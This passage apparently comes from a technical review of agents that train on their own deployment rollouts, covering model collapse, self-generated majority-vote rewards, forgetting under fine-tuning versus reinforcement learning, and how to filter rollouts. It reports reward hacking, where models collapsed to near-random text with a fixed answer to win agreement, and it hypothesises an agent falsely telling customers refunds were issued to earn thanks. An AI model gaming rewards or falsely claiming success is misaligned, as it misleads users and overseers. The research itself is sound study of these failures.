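In practice, an update usually moves the model only part of the way towards its lessons, which slows the drift. Riis shows that when new samples replace half of the training data instead of all of it, the variance added per round falls to a quarter. Training on the same lessons several times speeds the drift up. After the first update, the lessons no longer come from the current model, so the updates stop cancelling out. Further passes pull the model towards the particular attempts in the sample, including whatever happened in them by chance.

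Developers also often sample outputs at a temperature below 1, which makes a model choose its most probable options more often than its probabilities imply. Suppose the agent makes a single choice with a 25% chance of success. At a temperature of 0.7, only 17% of its rollouts succeed. If it trains on all of them and samples again at 0.7, the success rate falls to 10%, and another round lowers it to 4%. This decline happens without a judge, because low-temperature sampling itself favors whatever the agent already does most, and it would occur even with unlimited samples. If the agent had started at 75%, the same procedure would have improved it.

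Neural networks also have biases that affect how fast they lose diversity. Gilestro compared trained networks with the simple model and found that two generators of text-like sequences lost diversity more slowly than predicted, because they gave some probability to items they had never seen. An image generator lost diversity faster than predicted because it concentrated on its most common outputs.

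Finally, all tasks share the same weights, so training on invoice tasks can change how the agent edits an export page, for better or worse. It can also damage abilities that seem unrelated.

### Model collapse

The best-known experiment on this kind of training predates most language-model agents. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. They then used it to generate a dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process for nine generations. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better, fell from 115 to 34 after training on the real articles. It rose by 20 to 28 points when later generations trained only on generated text.

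Shumailov and colleagues named the effect model collapse. Early on, a model loses rare content, and later its outputs vary little and barely resemble the original data. They proved that a simple statistical model retrained in this way eventually loses all variety. Their language-model experiment involved more than drift, because they generated text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations and so favours common text, as a low temperature does.

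Keeping some original data can limit the damage. When Shumailov and colleagues included a random 10% of the original articles in every generation, performance declined only slightly, although these models also trained for ten passes instead of five. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) credits Gerstgrasser and colleagues, among others, with showing that the degradation stays bounded if each generation's data are added to all earlier data instead of replacing them. But *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a finding by Dohmatob and colleagues that collapse persists even when real and generated data are mixed, and an argument that accumulating data only delays it.

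Gilestro's model helps to reconcile these results. If each generation receives m real examples and many more generated ones, diversity settles at about 2m/(2m + 1) of its original level. One real example per generation preserves two-thirds of the diversity and ten preserve 95%, however many generated examples there are. But averages can hide the loss of rare skills. Each generation needs about 10,000 real examples to have a 63% chance of including a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000.

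For a deployed agent, verified successes and human demonstrations could serve as the real data. Replaying the agent's own earlier lessons isn't equivalent, since those lessons may contain the same errors. New requests from users may keep the tasks varied, but the agent's behavior can still become less varied.

### Rewards from the model's own answers

Several groups have tried to create a reward for self-training without outside labels, most often by majority voting. The model answers the same question many times, and each answer that matches the most common one earns a reward of 1. This usually requires a question with a short final answer, and a deployed agent rarely gets to repeat a task, but the experiments show what happens when a model supplies its own reward.

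He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) show in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that training with majority voting follows an odds formula like the one above. If training ran to completion each round, each round would multiply the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β), where β sets how strongly training penalises changes to the model. With β = 1, an answer that the model gives 40% of the time would rise to 64% after one round, 83% after two and 93% after three. The formula doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct. Real updates change the model less, but He and colleagues prove that it still converges on its first majority answer if that answer remains the majority answer and each update makes it more probable.

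Rewarding a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers can work well when the majority is usually right. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way, using 32 of its answers to each problem. When trained on either of two collections of problems, the model did about as well on new tests as one trained with correct answers, and its peak score was roughly double that of the original model. On a third collection, with 17,398 problems, performance peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, while training with correct answers continued to bring gains. The reward rose sharply during the collapse because the model had learned to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem, which guaranteed agreement. This is reward hacking, and stopping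 training before the collapse requires a small set of problems with known answers.

He and colleagues looked for settings that would prevent the decline. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small general model, with majority voting and four rewards based on the model's confidence, tuning each method separately. Every method eventually degraded in nearly all settings, and even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps. A reward based on the probability of the whole answer led to very short answers, because each added word lowers that probability. Two rewards for low average uncertainty led to repetitive text. *Co-rewarding* (2025) also reports sharp declines under majority voting in three Qwen models.

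He and colleagues tested whether the early gains came from correcting mistakes by training the same model separately on each of 25 problems, using one of the confidence rewards. Training changed the model's most likely answer from wrong to right on only two problems, and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model became more confident in its original answer. But training on six problems where the rewarded answers were mostly wrong still led the model to solve two other problems it had previously got wrong. Becoming more confident can help on problems where the model already leans towards the right answer, even if the answers rewarded in training are wrong.

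Results also depend heavily on the model. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen et al., 2026) compared Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, science and graph problems. Majority voting produced lasting gains only for Qwen models specialised in mathematics, and rewarding confidence caused collapse in every setting. Llama began to benefit from majority voting after supervised fine-tuning on detailed solutions with correct final answers, so majority voting seems to need a model that already reasons well.

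Wrong labels from outside did much less harm to the same models. Rahman and colleagues replaced some correct answers with the model's own most common wrong answer. In most settings, performance barely changed with up to 30% of labels wrong. Qwen models tolerated 70% in mathematics and science but deteriorated at 50% on graph problems, as Llama models did in mathematics and science. Outside labels probably do less harm partly because the remaining correct ones stay correct as the model changes. A majority vote changes with the model, so an error that becomes more common also becomes more likely to win the next vote.

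### An agent that judges its own work for a year

Kongsilp studied a situation closer to deployment. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, attempted 30 shopping tasks a day in WebShop, a simulated online shop. Each night, it trained an adapter on the attempts that a judge had accepted. The judge was either an oracle or the model itself. Kongsilp ran each version five times, although one self-judging run crashed. The scores below are averages out of 100 on 50 tasks that the agent never trained on.

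At first, the two judges worked about equally well. The agent started with a score of about 13 and after a week reached 62 with the oracle and 55 with its own judgment. After two weeks, it scored 63 with the oracle but 27 with its own judgment, compared with 14 for an agent that never trained. Another self-judging version, which could also read the user's reactions, ran for a year. It peaked at 52 around day 6, was back at its starting level by day 14 and finished at 5. The oracle version finished the year at 61.

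Most of what the agents gained and lost was the habit of making a purchase. Before training, the agent bought something in 19% of the test tasks and usually ran out of steps. After training with the oracle, it bought something in 99%, but its purchases matched the requests no better than before. Across all the WebShop experiments, the agents whose scores had collapsed bought something in 4% of tasks. A skill this simple may be unusually easy to learn and unlearn, so the same pattern might not appear in more complex work.

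The two-outcome model doesn't fully explain the decline. Failures made up 17% to 47% of the self-judging agents' lessons, so if the agents had refit those lessons exactly, their success rates would have been between 53% and 83%. The judge may have become less accurate as the agent changed, or repeated passes over the lessons may have amplified their errors. The comparison with the oracle version also isn't entirely fair, because only the self-judging agents could retry rejected attempts and train on pairs of better and worse attempts. Kongsilp found that the share of failures only weakly predicted which self-judging agents did worst.

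The effect of training on a single failed attempt was clearer in agents that learned only from attempts a separate judge accepted after reading users' reactions. The judge accepted at most six attempts on the first night, so one failure could make up most of that night's training. Of 20 such agents, seven trained on a failed attempt that night, and six of those seven finished two weeks later with scores between 0 and 3. Among the other 13, the only one to finish below 28 never had an attempt accepted.

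### When failed rollouts help

An experiment with web agents seems to contradict the idea that failed rollouts are bad training data. Ding (2026), in *AgentHER*, collected 3,000 failed and 500 successful rollouts on WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites, and fine-tuned four models on them in different ways. The table shows the percentage of 200 new tasks that each model completed.

| Training data | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
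|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 13.7 | 20.9 | 8.2 | 6.5 |
| Failures, unmarked | 18.0 | 25.6 | 13.9 | 12.7 |
| Failures, marked as failed | 18.6 | 26.1 | 14.5 | 13.1 |
| Successes only | 22.3 | 29.9 | 17.8 | 16.4 |
| Pairs of a success and a failure on the same task | 24.4 | 32.1 | 21.0 | 19.4 |

Even training on unmarked failures improved all four models. But a different model, GPT-3.5, had produced the rollouts, so the cancellation argument doesn't apply. The models could learn useful steps, or just the format of a web agent's actions, from attempts they wouldn't have made themselves. About 63% of the failures were incomplete or broke one of the task's conditions, and such attempts often contain a lot of correct work. Training on successes still helped more, with only a sixth as many rollouts. Ding didn't test training a model on its own unmarked failures, which is the case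 that matters for an agent learning from deployment.

Adding a note that an attempt had failed made little difference, since fine-tuning still makes the actions that follow the note more probable. The pairs of successful and failed attempts worked better because Ding's preference method trains the model to make the successful attempt more probable relative to the failed one. The method needs both outcomes for the same task, which deployment rarely provides.

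A policy gradient can also use failures as negative examples by subtracting the average reward on a task from the reward of each attempt, as GRPO does. As *KL for a KL* shows, subtracting the same amount from every reward doesn't change the average update, because the updates for a constant reward cancel. But it does make individual updates more consistent. In the billing example, it reduces the variance of the update from a single rollout by 56%. This helps an agent considerably when it learns from a few dozen rollouts, provided the judge is right about which ones failed.

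When all attempts at a task fail, each one's reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from them. *The Cost of Failure* (2026) proposes an additional reward for valid tool calls, which can still favor the failed attempts with fewer tool errors. These errors are already recorded, so the reward can be computed without judging the outcome. But a billing agent can run every command without an error and still round the invoices wrongly. The paper also finds that errors left in an agent's history make it less likely to succeed in its remaining steps, so learning to avoid them has some value even when the outcome is unknown.

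Some failed attempts also contain steps worth imitating. *Exploring Expert Failures Improves LLM Agent Tuning* (2025) looks for actions in a stronger agent's failed rollouts that lead to success when another attempt continues from them. Riis argues that keeping only polished results helps a model reproduce finished work but can remove the dead ends and corrections from which it could learn to debug. For example, if an agent breaks a test, notices the error and repairs it during a successful rollout, deleting the failed part would also remove the example of how to recover.

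## How new training overwrites existing abilities

An agent can get worse even when every example it trains on is correct. Its tasks share the same weights, so training on invoices can also change how it writes database queries or refuses harmful requests. The loss (the quantity that training minimizes) doesn't measure performance on these other tasks.

### Why fitting one task disturbs another

Suppose the log-odds that an agent asks before deleting a file are the sum of two numbers, one shared by all tasks and one specific to the kind of task. The shared number starts at 2 and the specific ones at 0, so the agent asks 88% of the time on every task. On invoice tasks the files are temporary and asking wastes time, so the agent is trained on lessons to ask only 12% of the time, which requires log-odds of −2. Gradient descent lowers both numbers by 2, because they affect the output equally.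 The shared number is now 0, so the agent asks only half the time on export tasks, although no lesson concerned exports. Lowering the invoice number alone by 4 would have fitted the lessons equally well, but nothing in the loss favours that solution.

In a real network, a small update on a new task changes the loss on an old one by approximately

ΔL_old ≈ −η ∇L_old · ∇L_new

Training on a new task also helps the old one if the two tasks' gradients point in similar directions, but raises the old task's loss if they point in opposing directions. When a developer trains on both tasks together, the old task's gradient counteracts this rise as soon as it begins. A narrow stream of lessons doesn't include the old task, so the updates lack this correction.

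Overwriting an existing ability differs from failing to keep a new one. If an agent learns a customer's rounding rule and then forgets it, the developer has wasted some training, and tests on the trained task will reveal the loss. If an update breaks the agent's database queries, the agent is worse than the version the developer released, and the developer may have no test that would detect the damage.

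Some abilities that seem to be gone are only suppressed. *Awakening the Sleeping Agent* (2026) examined a model heavily specialised for writing proofs in the language Lean. Its accuracy on a general test of calling software tools had fallen from 89.4% to nearly zero. Fine-tuning on 100 examples of tool use within Lean restored much of this ability, including for tools unrelated to Lean. So few examples could hardly have taught general tool use from scratch. But a deployed agent with a suppressed ability would still fail at tasks that need it until somebody noticed the problem.

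### Why deployment data are prone to it

Deployed agents usually receive many more requests for some tasks than for others. A batch of rollouts may contain no examples of a rare task, such as a database migration. Requests also arrive in bursts. At the end of the month, nearly all of a night's rollouts may concern invoices, so many consecutive updates push the shared weights in the same direction.

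The records also contain text that the current model did not write. Supervised fine-tuning on a complete record would train the model to imitate customers' complaints and server logs. Developers can avoid this by computing the loss only on the agent's own words and actions. But some of those may come from an older version of the model, and the current version may assign them low probability. Training on unlikely words and actions changes the weights much more than training on likely ones. In the earlier example with a single log-odds, training on an action that the agent takes 1% of the time raises the log-odds by 0.99 times the step size, compared with 0.1 times for an action that it takes 90% of the time.

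### Supervised fine-tuning compared with reinforcement learning

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) tested how much the source of the training data matters. They took four models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters, and trained each on one of three tasks: following precise instructions (IFEval), answering general-knowledge questions (MMLU) or combining given numbers to reach a target (Countdown). They then tested each model on the other two tasks, on mathematics problems and on two safety datasets.

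In supervised fine-tuning, the models learned to imitate correct answers from a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B. The reinforcement learning runs used GRPO, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. A third method was REINFORCE, a classical policy gradient algorithm that, unlike GRPO, doesn't compare each reward with a group average. The table gives the results for the two larger trained models in percentage points. In each cell, the first number is the gain on the trained task and the second is the average drop on the other tasks. A negative drop is an improvement.

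| Model and trained task | Supervised fine-tuning | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, IFEval | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, MMLU | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, IFEval | 24.2 / 5.6 | 5.7 / 2.9 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, MMLU | 9.4 / 14.6 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 / 29.2 | 11.9 / −0.1 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

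Supervised fine-tuning often lowered performance on other tasks by more than it improved performance on the trained task. In a further test of conversation, Llama 8B's answers beat GPT-4's 41.6% of the time before training. That rate fell to zero after supervised fine-tuning on Countdown, a number puzzle, but was 42.0% after GRPO. The fall probably reflects a change in answering style as well as lost ability. A lower learning rate reduced forgetting, but the models then didn't reach the same accuracy on the trained task, even with five times as many passes over the data.

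GRPO differs from supervised fine-tuning in three ways. It trains on fresh outputs of the current model, it weights each output by how its reward compares with the group's average, and it usually includes a penalty for moving away from the initial model. The penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log (p(y) / q(y))

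Chen and colleagues removed the penalty and found about the same balance of gains and losses, except when they trained Llama models on IFEval. Training with REINFORCE usually produced smaller gains than GRPO but, outside IFEval, no more forgetting. These results suggest that the comparison with the group's average isn't responsible either, which leaves the on-policy data as the remaining explanation.

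The training data must also be updated as the model changes. When the models imitated their own correct answers, all collected before training began, they still forgot a great deal. When the researchers collected new answers at the start of each pass, two Qwen models matched or exceeded the accuracy that ordinary supervised fine-tuning achieved on IFEval and MMLU, and they forgot little or nothing. Supervised fine-tuning on answers saved from a GRPO run caused only slightly more forgetting than GRPO itself.

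This is encouraging for a developer who trains an agent on last night's rollouts, which are nearly on-policy. Chen and colleagues conclude that such data are safer to learn from than other agents' experience. But a checker had confirmed every answer in their supervised training data, and the developer of a deployed agent usually can't confirm every answer.

### The mode-seeking argument

Chen and colleagues were surprised by the result, because a common argument predicts the opposite. It starts from the fact that both training methods reduce a KL divergence from an ideal policy π*. The supervised loss is

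−Σ π*(y | x) log π(y | x) = KL(π*‖π) + a constant

This "forward" divergence is large when the model rarely does something that the ideal policy often does, so training spreads the model's probability over everything in the examples. For reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength β, the ideal policy is the initial model π₀ with each output reweighted by e^(r/β). The objective then becomes

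E[r] − β KL(π‖π₀) = −β KL(π‖π*) + a constant

This divergence is called "reverse" because the model comes first in it. It is large when the model often does things the ideal policy rarely does. A model can keep it fairly low by concentrating on one mode (a region where the ideal policy puts a lot of probability) and neglecting the others, which is why researchers call reinforcement learning mode-seeking. By this reasoning, reinforcement learning should make a model lose old abilities more readily than supervised fine-tuning does.

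Chen and colleagues tested the argument in a simulation where the ideal policy has two bell-shaped modes, an old one representing existing knowledge and a new one representing the new task. The argument held when the model was a single bell curve. By the time the model's overlap with the new mode had risen by 0.9, its overlap with the old mode had fallen by 0.64 under forward KL and 0.70 under reverse KL.

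Because a language model can do many things, the next experiment represented the model as two bell curves, one already near the old mode and one some distance from the new mode. Training with forward KL on samples from the new mode stretched the second curve towards them and took probability from the first, which reduced the overlap with the old mode by 0.12. Training with reverse KL on the model's own samples moved the second curve to the new mode and left the first largely intact, since the first already matched part of the ideal policy. If a model has a separate part that can adapt to the new task, mode-seeking can protect the rest.

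When the researchers moved the new mode further away, reverse KL also began to cause forgetting. Their argument also doesn't fully match their experiments, because the formula for reverse KL depends on the penalty, yet GRPO usually preserved old abilities equally well without it.

### Forgetting and distance from the original model

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, offer an explanation that doesn't rely on a penalty. They trained dozens of versions of Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and compared versions with the same accuracy on the new task. Those trained with GRPO kept nearly all of their performance on six unrelated benchmarks, while those trained with supervised fine-tuning got worse at them. The researchers found a similar difference between the two methods when they trained a robot model to pick up a can and tested it on opening and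 closing drawers.

To find out what determines forgetting, they needed many more training runs than is practical with a language model. They first trained a small image network to recognise clothing and to tell even digits from odd ones. They then trained it further on the digits alone, about 500 times with each method, and measured how much it forgot about clothing. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so the network could solve the task in many ways. Forgetting closely followed one quantity:

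E[KL(π₀(· | x)‖π(· | x))], averaged over inputs x from the new task

KL divergence measures how far the new model's outputs have moved from the original model's on the new task. A quadratic function of this quantity explained 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96), regardless of the training method. The best measure of weight changes explained 58%, and the best measure of changes in the network's internal activations explained 55%. In the language models, the KL curve explained 71%. A developer can measure KL divergence without data from old tasks, which is useful because nobody can list everything a language model can do.

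Reinforcement learning changes the outputs less than supervised fine-tuning does because it starts from what the model already does. Suppose the billing agent chooses fix A 30% of the time, fix B 10% and fix C 60%, and only A and B work. If training raises the two working fixes in proportion, the agent uses A 75% of the time and B 25%. The divergence from its old behaviour, KL(π‖π₀), is ln(1/0.4) ≈ 0.92. Supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations that all use fix B produces an equally successful agent, but with a divergence of ln(1/0.1) ≈ 2.30.

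Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealised assumptions, a policy gradient with a reward of 0 or 1 converges to the successful policy closest to the starting one. Neural networks don't generally satisfy these assumptions. The theorem also measures closeness with KL(π‖π₀), while the formula that predicts forgetting uses the opposite direction. The direction made little difference in the image network, where KL(π‖π₀) explained 93% of the variation in forgetting.

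Two further experiments support the explanation. On the chemistry questions, a method that sampled fresh answers and trained only on the correct ones preserved old abilities about as well as GRPO. A method that learned from both good and bad examples written by other models caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning. So freshly sampled data helped, and negative examples made little difference. In the image network, the researchers calculated the correct labels closest to the original model's outputs, and supervised fine-tuning on them caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

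### Where the two papers agree and differ

Both papers find that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, and both attribute this to on-policy data. They disagree about how well KL divergence predicts forgetting. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between the two across their two smallest models, three tasks and three training methods. For instance, when Llama 1B learned MMLU from its own earlier answers, the divergence was 39.3 and its average score on other tasks fell by 34.6 points. When it learned from the larger model's answers, the divergence rose to 48.4, but the score fell by only 28.9 points.

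Part of the disagreement may come from combining different tasks. In the data from Chen and colleagues, KL divergences reach 1,254.7 on Countdown but stay below 50 on MMLU, so a single curve is unlikely to fit both. They also estimated each divergence from only 100 examples. KL divergence may be a good guide to damage when a developer compares ways of training one model on one task, but a poor guide when comparing damage across tasks.

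The papers also seem to conflict over training on a model's own earlier answers. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, of all distributions containing only correct answers, the closest to the original model is its own correct answers in the proportions it produces them. Training on them should therefore do little harm, yet in the experiments by Chen and colleagues it did a lot. This is probably because they trained the model twice on at most five answers per question, so it fitted those particular answers instead of the distribution they came from. After this training on IFEval, Llama 1B's divergence from the original model was 52.4, compared with 2.6 after GRPO.

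### Forgetting in agents

Agents trained with reinforcement learning often keep their earlier skills too. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 agents in one simulated environment and then another, covering all 20 ordered pairs of five environments. They found little forgetting overall. For example, when an agent trained in the WebShop environment was then trained on a crafting game, its WebShop score fell only from 86.5 to 86.32.

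Agents were more likely to lose abilities they hadn't practised. When a 7-billion-parameter agent trained only on BabyAI, a grid world, its WebShop score fell from 28.59 to 10.25. Xi and colleagues explain that BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and that the agent learned to rely on this list, which WebShop doesn't provide. The effect also depended on the model. The same training raised a 3-billion-parameter agent's WebShop score from 15.30 to 28.36 but lowered its score on household tasks from 13.19 to 4.50. A company's own software could create a similar dependence, for instance if its tools always suggest the next command.

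Forgetting can also stop an agent from learning anything more. In *Natural Language Actor-Critic*, Hong, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a single model to choose an action, predict and criticise its consequences, and write a better action to learn from. They trained it on mathematics, a guessing game and customer service. Parts of the method relied on the model's existing ability to follow instructions, which training gradually weakened. In every run, the training score eventually collapsed to zero. Penalising the model for diverging from its initial version on the instructions used in those parts prevented the collapse. But the extra training didn't significantly improve the final results, so they left out the penalty by default and stopped training early.

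Effects on general knowledge and reasoning have been mixed. *Scaling Agentic Capabilities via Grounded Interaction Synthesis* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on several collections of agent rollouts and tested it on five general benchmarks. Scores rose on some and fell on others, and the best results came from a varied collection of simulated tasks. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models on a non-agent task, predicting their own behaviour. Llama-3.1-8B gained 2.6 percentage points on the general-knowledge test MMLU-Pro, while Qwen3-8B lost 4.6 and GPT-OSS-20B lost 5.1.

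Safety training seems to be easy to damage. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) trained models with 3 billion to 32 billion parameters to be safe, then fine-tuned them on school mathematics problems. The further a model's outputs moved from those of the safety-trained version, the more its safety and helpfulness scores fell. Larger models lost less. Shenfeld and colleagues found no such advantage when fine-tuning models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on chemistry. Neither experiment used agent rollouts, but if mathematics problems can weaken safety training, rollouts involving unfamiliar software may too.

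### What reinforcement learning does not prevent

Reinforcement learning on an agent's own rollouts can teach it harmful behaviour. On-policy data keep each update close to the current model, but the reward determines which behaviour the updates reinforce. The theorem in *RL's Razor* applies to any reward of 0 or 1, including a wrong one. If a judge rewards an agent whenever customers thank it, training finds the nearest behaviour that gets thanks, which may be telling customers it has issued refunds when it hasn't. The agent could become less honest while keeping all its other abilities.

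Forgetting can happen even with a correct reward and a balanced set of tasks. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) recorded each test problem's success rate throughout training. They define the attained gain as the rise from the initial rate to the best rate so far, and the unrecovered loss as the fall from that best rate to the current one. When they trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics with GRPO, the attained gain averaged 28.2 percentage points and the unrecovered loss averaged 17.5. Measuring only the net improvement of 10.7 points would miss that the model had lost more than half of what it gained.

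One cause is that the model's progress changes what it trains on. GRPO provides no training signal when every attempt at a task gets the same reward. Once an agent fixes every invoice, invoices stop contributing to its updates, and nothing counters the changes that other tasks make to the shared weights. If the agent then loses the skill so completely that every attempt fails, it again gets no signal to help it recover. On a set of arithmetic puzzles, a model trained with GRPO largely stopped improving within 150 steps, as the share of puzzles that provided a signal fell towards zero. Its final success rate was 31.8%, compared with 58.6% when training also replayed earlier successes.

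To isolate the effect of order, Shen and colleagues saved the successful answers from GRPO runs and used them for supervised fine-tuning, once in their original order and once shuffled. The original order caused more unrecovered loss in all six combinations of model and task. For a Llama model learning to program, the original order led to an unrecovered loss of 12.4 points and a final success rate of 53.2%, compared with 4.3 points and 57.0% after shuffling. Since the answers were identical, the difference came from their order. Bursts of similar requests in deployment could have the same effect.

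Agents that search the web and use tools show a similar pattern. *Agentic-OPD* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO in five domains and saved many versions during training. In every domain, even the best version failed on some tasks that another version had solved. Luck may explain part of this, since at least one of 100 versions will very likely solve a task that each solves one time in ten. But luck can't explain the difference Shen and colleagues found between ordered and shuffled data.

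A KL penalty doesn't reliably prevent overwriting. In the mathematics experiments by Shen and colleagues, training at high learning rates sometimes collapsed despite the penalty. The penalty also keeps the model close to its original version, so it can protect only the abilities that version had. This was enough for Hong and colleagues, whose agent was losing an original ability, but it doesn't preserve skills learned in deployment.

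On-policy training also doesn't correct an imbalance in users' requests. The current model generates the actions, but users still decide which tasks it attempts. Even if every lesson an agent learns is correct, it can lose abilities if most of those lessons come from one kind of customer-service request. Deployed agents also rarely train exactly on-policy. Most systems that learn from deployment would have to keep collecting new data while also learning from older versions' outputs, and Shenfeld and colleagues did not test algorithms that do this.

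## Choosing which rollouts to learn from

A filter selects which rollouts to use for training. For the billing agent, it could be a program that reads the day's 100 rollouts every night and passes some of them on to training. If it passes on failed rollouts by mistake, the agent learns to repeat those failures. The filter also determines which tasks the agent practises, so a poorly designed one can cause the agent to forget how to do tasks it rarely selects.

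### The decisions behind a filter

The judge can be a program, a person, another model or the agent itself. The information the judge gets matters as much as the choice of judge. A judge that reads only the developer's "ok" can't catch a mistake the developer missed, and one that relies on the agent's summary may accept a false claim of success.

A judge can abstain instead of accepting or rejecting a rollout. Under supervised fine-tuning, abstaining has the same effect as rejecting, because the rollout stays out of the training data either way. If the training method also uses negative examples, rejecting a rollout makes the agent's actions in it less likely, while abstaining does not.

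Most judges score each rollout, and the developer sets the threshold for accepting it. Suppose 25 of the day's 100 rollouts succeeded. A loose threshold that accepts 80% of successes and 20% of failures gives the agent 35 lessons, 15 of them failures. A strict one that accepts 40% of successes and 5% of failures gives it about 14 lessons, four of them failures. By the odds formula derived earlier, the strict threshold multiplies the odds of success by 8 per round and the loose one by 4, but the strict threshold's smaller sample makes the result depend more on chance. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026), which trained agents to do machine-learning research, found that lowering the threshold produced more lessons but noisier ones, and that the smaller, cleaner set worked better.

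Even if a judge rarely accepts failures, they can make up much of the training data when the agent rarely succeeds. If a judge accepts 50% of successful rollouts and 3% of failed ones, failures make up 15% of the training data for an agent that succeeds 25% of the time, but 53% for an agent that succeeds only 5% of the time. The judge's acceptance threshold therefore needs the most care at the start, when the agent is weakest.

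Finally, the agent may be able to influence its judge. When a model's reward comes from a majority vote among its own answers, training can change the vote. Rahman and colleagues describe a small Qwen model that correctly calculated that a solution needs 68.4 grams of sucrose but gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to an unrelated physics problem, and received full reward both times because all its attempts agreed. Training the agent doesn't change a separate judge with fixed weights, but the agent can still learn to produce outputs that the judge mistakes for success.

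### Training on verified successes

The simplest reliable filter is rejection sampling, which means sampling many attempts and keeping those that an oracle accepts. *STaR* (2022) is the classic example. It used questions with known answers to teach language models to reason. The model first sees a few worked examples, then writes its reasoning and an answer for each question. A program keeps the reasoning that led to a correct answer. When the model gets a question wrong, it receives the correct answer as a hint and writes reasoning that leads to it. The developers then fine-tune the model on both kinds of reasoning and repeat the process.

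The recipe is older than STaR. Kongsilp traces it from expert iteration, a 2017 method that combined learning with search, through rejection-sampling fine-tuning and ReST in 2023 to ReST-EM in 2024. All of these methods generate attempts, keep the ones a checker accepts and train on those.

STaR needs a model that already succeeds sometimes. GPT-2 was too weak to improve this way even at arithmetic. The odds formula gives the same result, since multiplying odds of zero leaves them at zero. STaR also checks only the final answer, so it works badly on yes-or-no questions, where about half of all guesses pass and their poor reasoning gets into the training data. A billing agent could similarly produce correct invoices after skipping a required check. According to *EpiCaR* (2026), STaR often makes a model less well calibrated, so its confidence becomes a worse guide to whether it is right. This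 is a particular problem if a developer wants to filter later rollouts by the model's confidence.

### Five judges in a simulated shop

In deployment there is usually no checker, so the developer needs another way to judge rollouts. Kongsilp compared the alternatives in the experiments that produced the year-long decline described earlier. The study covers 127 runs, most lasting 14 to 60 days, with about 351,000 attempts in total. In most runs, Qwen3-0.6B followed the same daily routine in WebShop. A simulated user reacted to each result. Each night's training also included recent lessons, for a total of up to 150 examples.

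The oracle accepted attempts that earned at least half of the possible reward. The second judge, the "stated verdict", followed a fixed rule and knew which kind of reaction the simulated user had chosen, so it could not misread the reaction. The third and fourth judges were the agent reviewing its own steps, one with the user's words and one without. The fifth was a separate model that read only the user's side of the exchange.

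The first experiment compared all of these except the separate reader. The table shows the average score out of 100 on unseen tasks after 14 days, with the standard deviation across runs. All agents started at about 13.

| Judge | Score on day 14 |
|---|---|
| Oracle | 63.2 ± 0.2 |
| Stated verdict | 41.6 ± 23.1 |
| The agent itself | 27.0 ± 11.9 |
| The agent itself, with the user's words | 23.1 ± 17.0 |
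| None (no training) | 14.2 ± 2.2 |

Reading the user's words didn't help the agent judge itself. Like the self-judging agent described earlier, the version that also read them had done much better on day 7, averaging 45. Selecting rollouts by the stated verdict was accurate but gave each agent at most seven lessons in two weeks, none of them from failed rollouts. Three of the five agents trained this way still reached 54 to 61, while the other two stayed between 14 and 19. So few lessons could be enough because the agents mainly had to learn to complete a purchase.

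Kongsilp also tested whether the self-judging agents declined because new training overwrote the adapter. One design halved the learning rate every four days. Another froze the adapter every two days and added a new one, and a third did the same with progressively smaller adapters. Across these three designs and the standard one, average scores fell from 46 to 53 on day 7 to between 26 and 38 on day 14. Even the best design lost more than a quarter of its peak score, so protecting old weights didn't solve the problem.

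### Telling approval from politeness

The separate reader, which Kongsilp calls a "feedback sense", is a second copy of Qwen3-0.6B with its own adapter. Its input is the user's request, what the user says next, and the type of move the user is making, such as repeating the request or leaving. The input excludes the agent's work, and the reader's weights stay fixed while the agent is trained.

The reader scores each attempt 100 for exactly right, 80 for acceptable, 20 for partly wrong, or 0 for wrong. It answers "null" if the case is unclear, and it also abstains when its confidence falls below a threshold. The scale has no middle score so that the reader must judge the attempt as closer to right or wrong, or else abstain. An attempt that scores 100 becomes a lesson with full weight, and one that scores 80 becomes a lesson with half the weight. After a 20 or 0, the agent tries the shopping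 task again, and a successful second attempt becomes a lesson.

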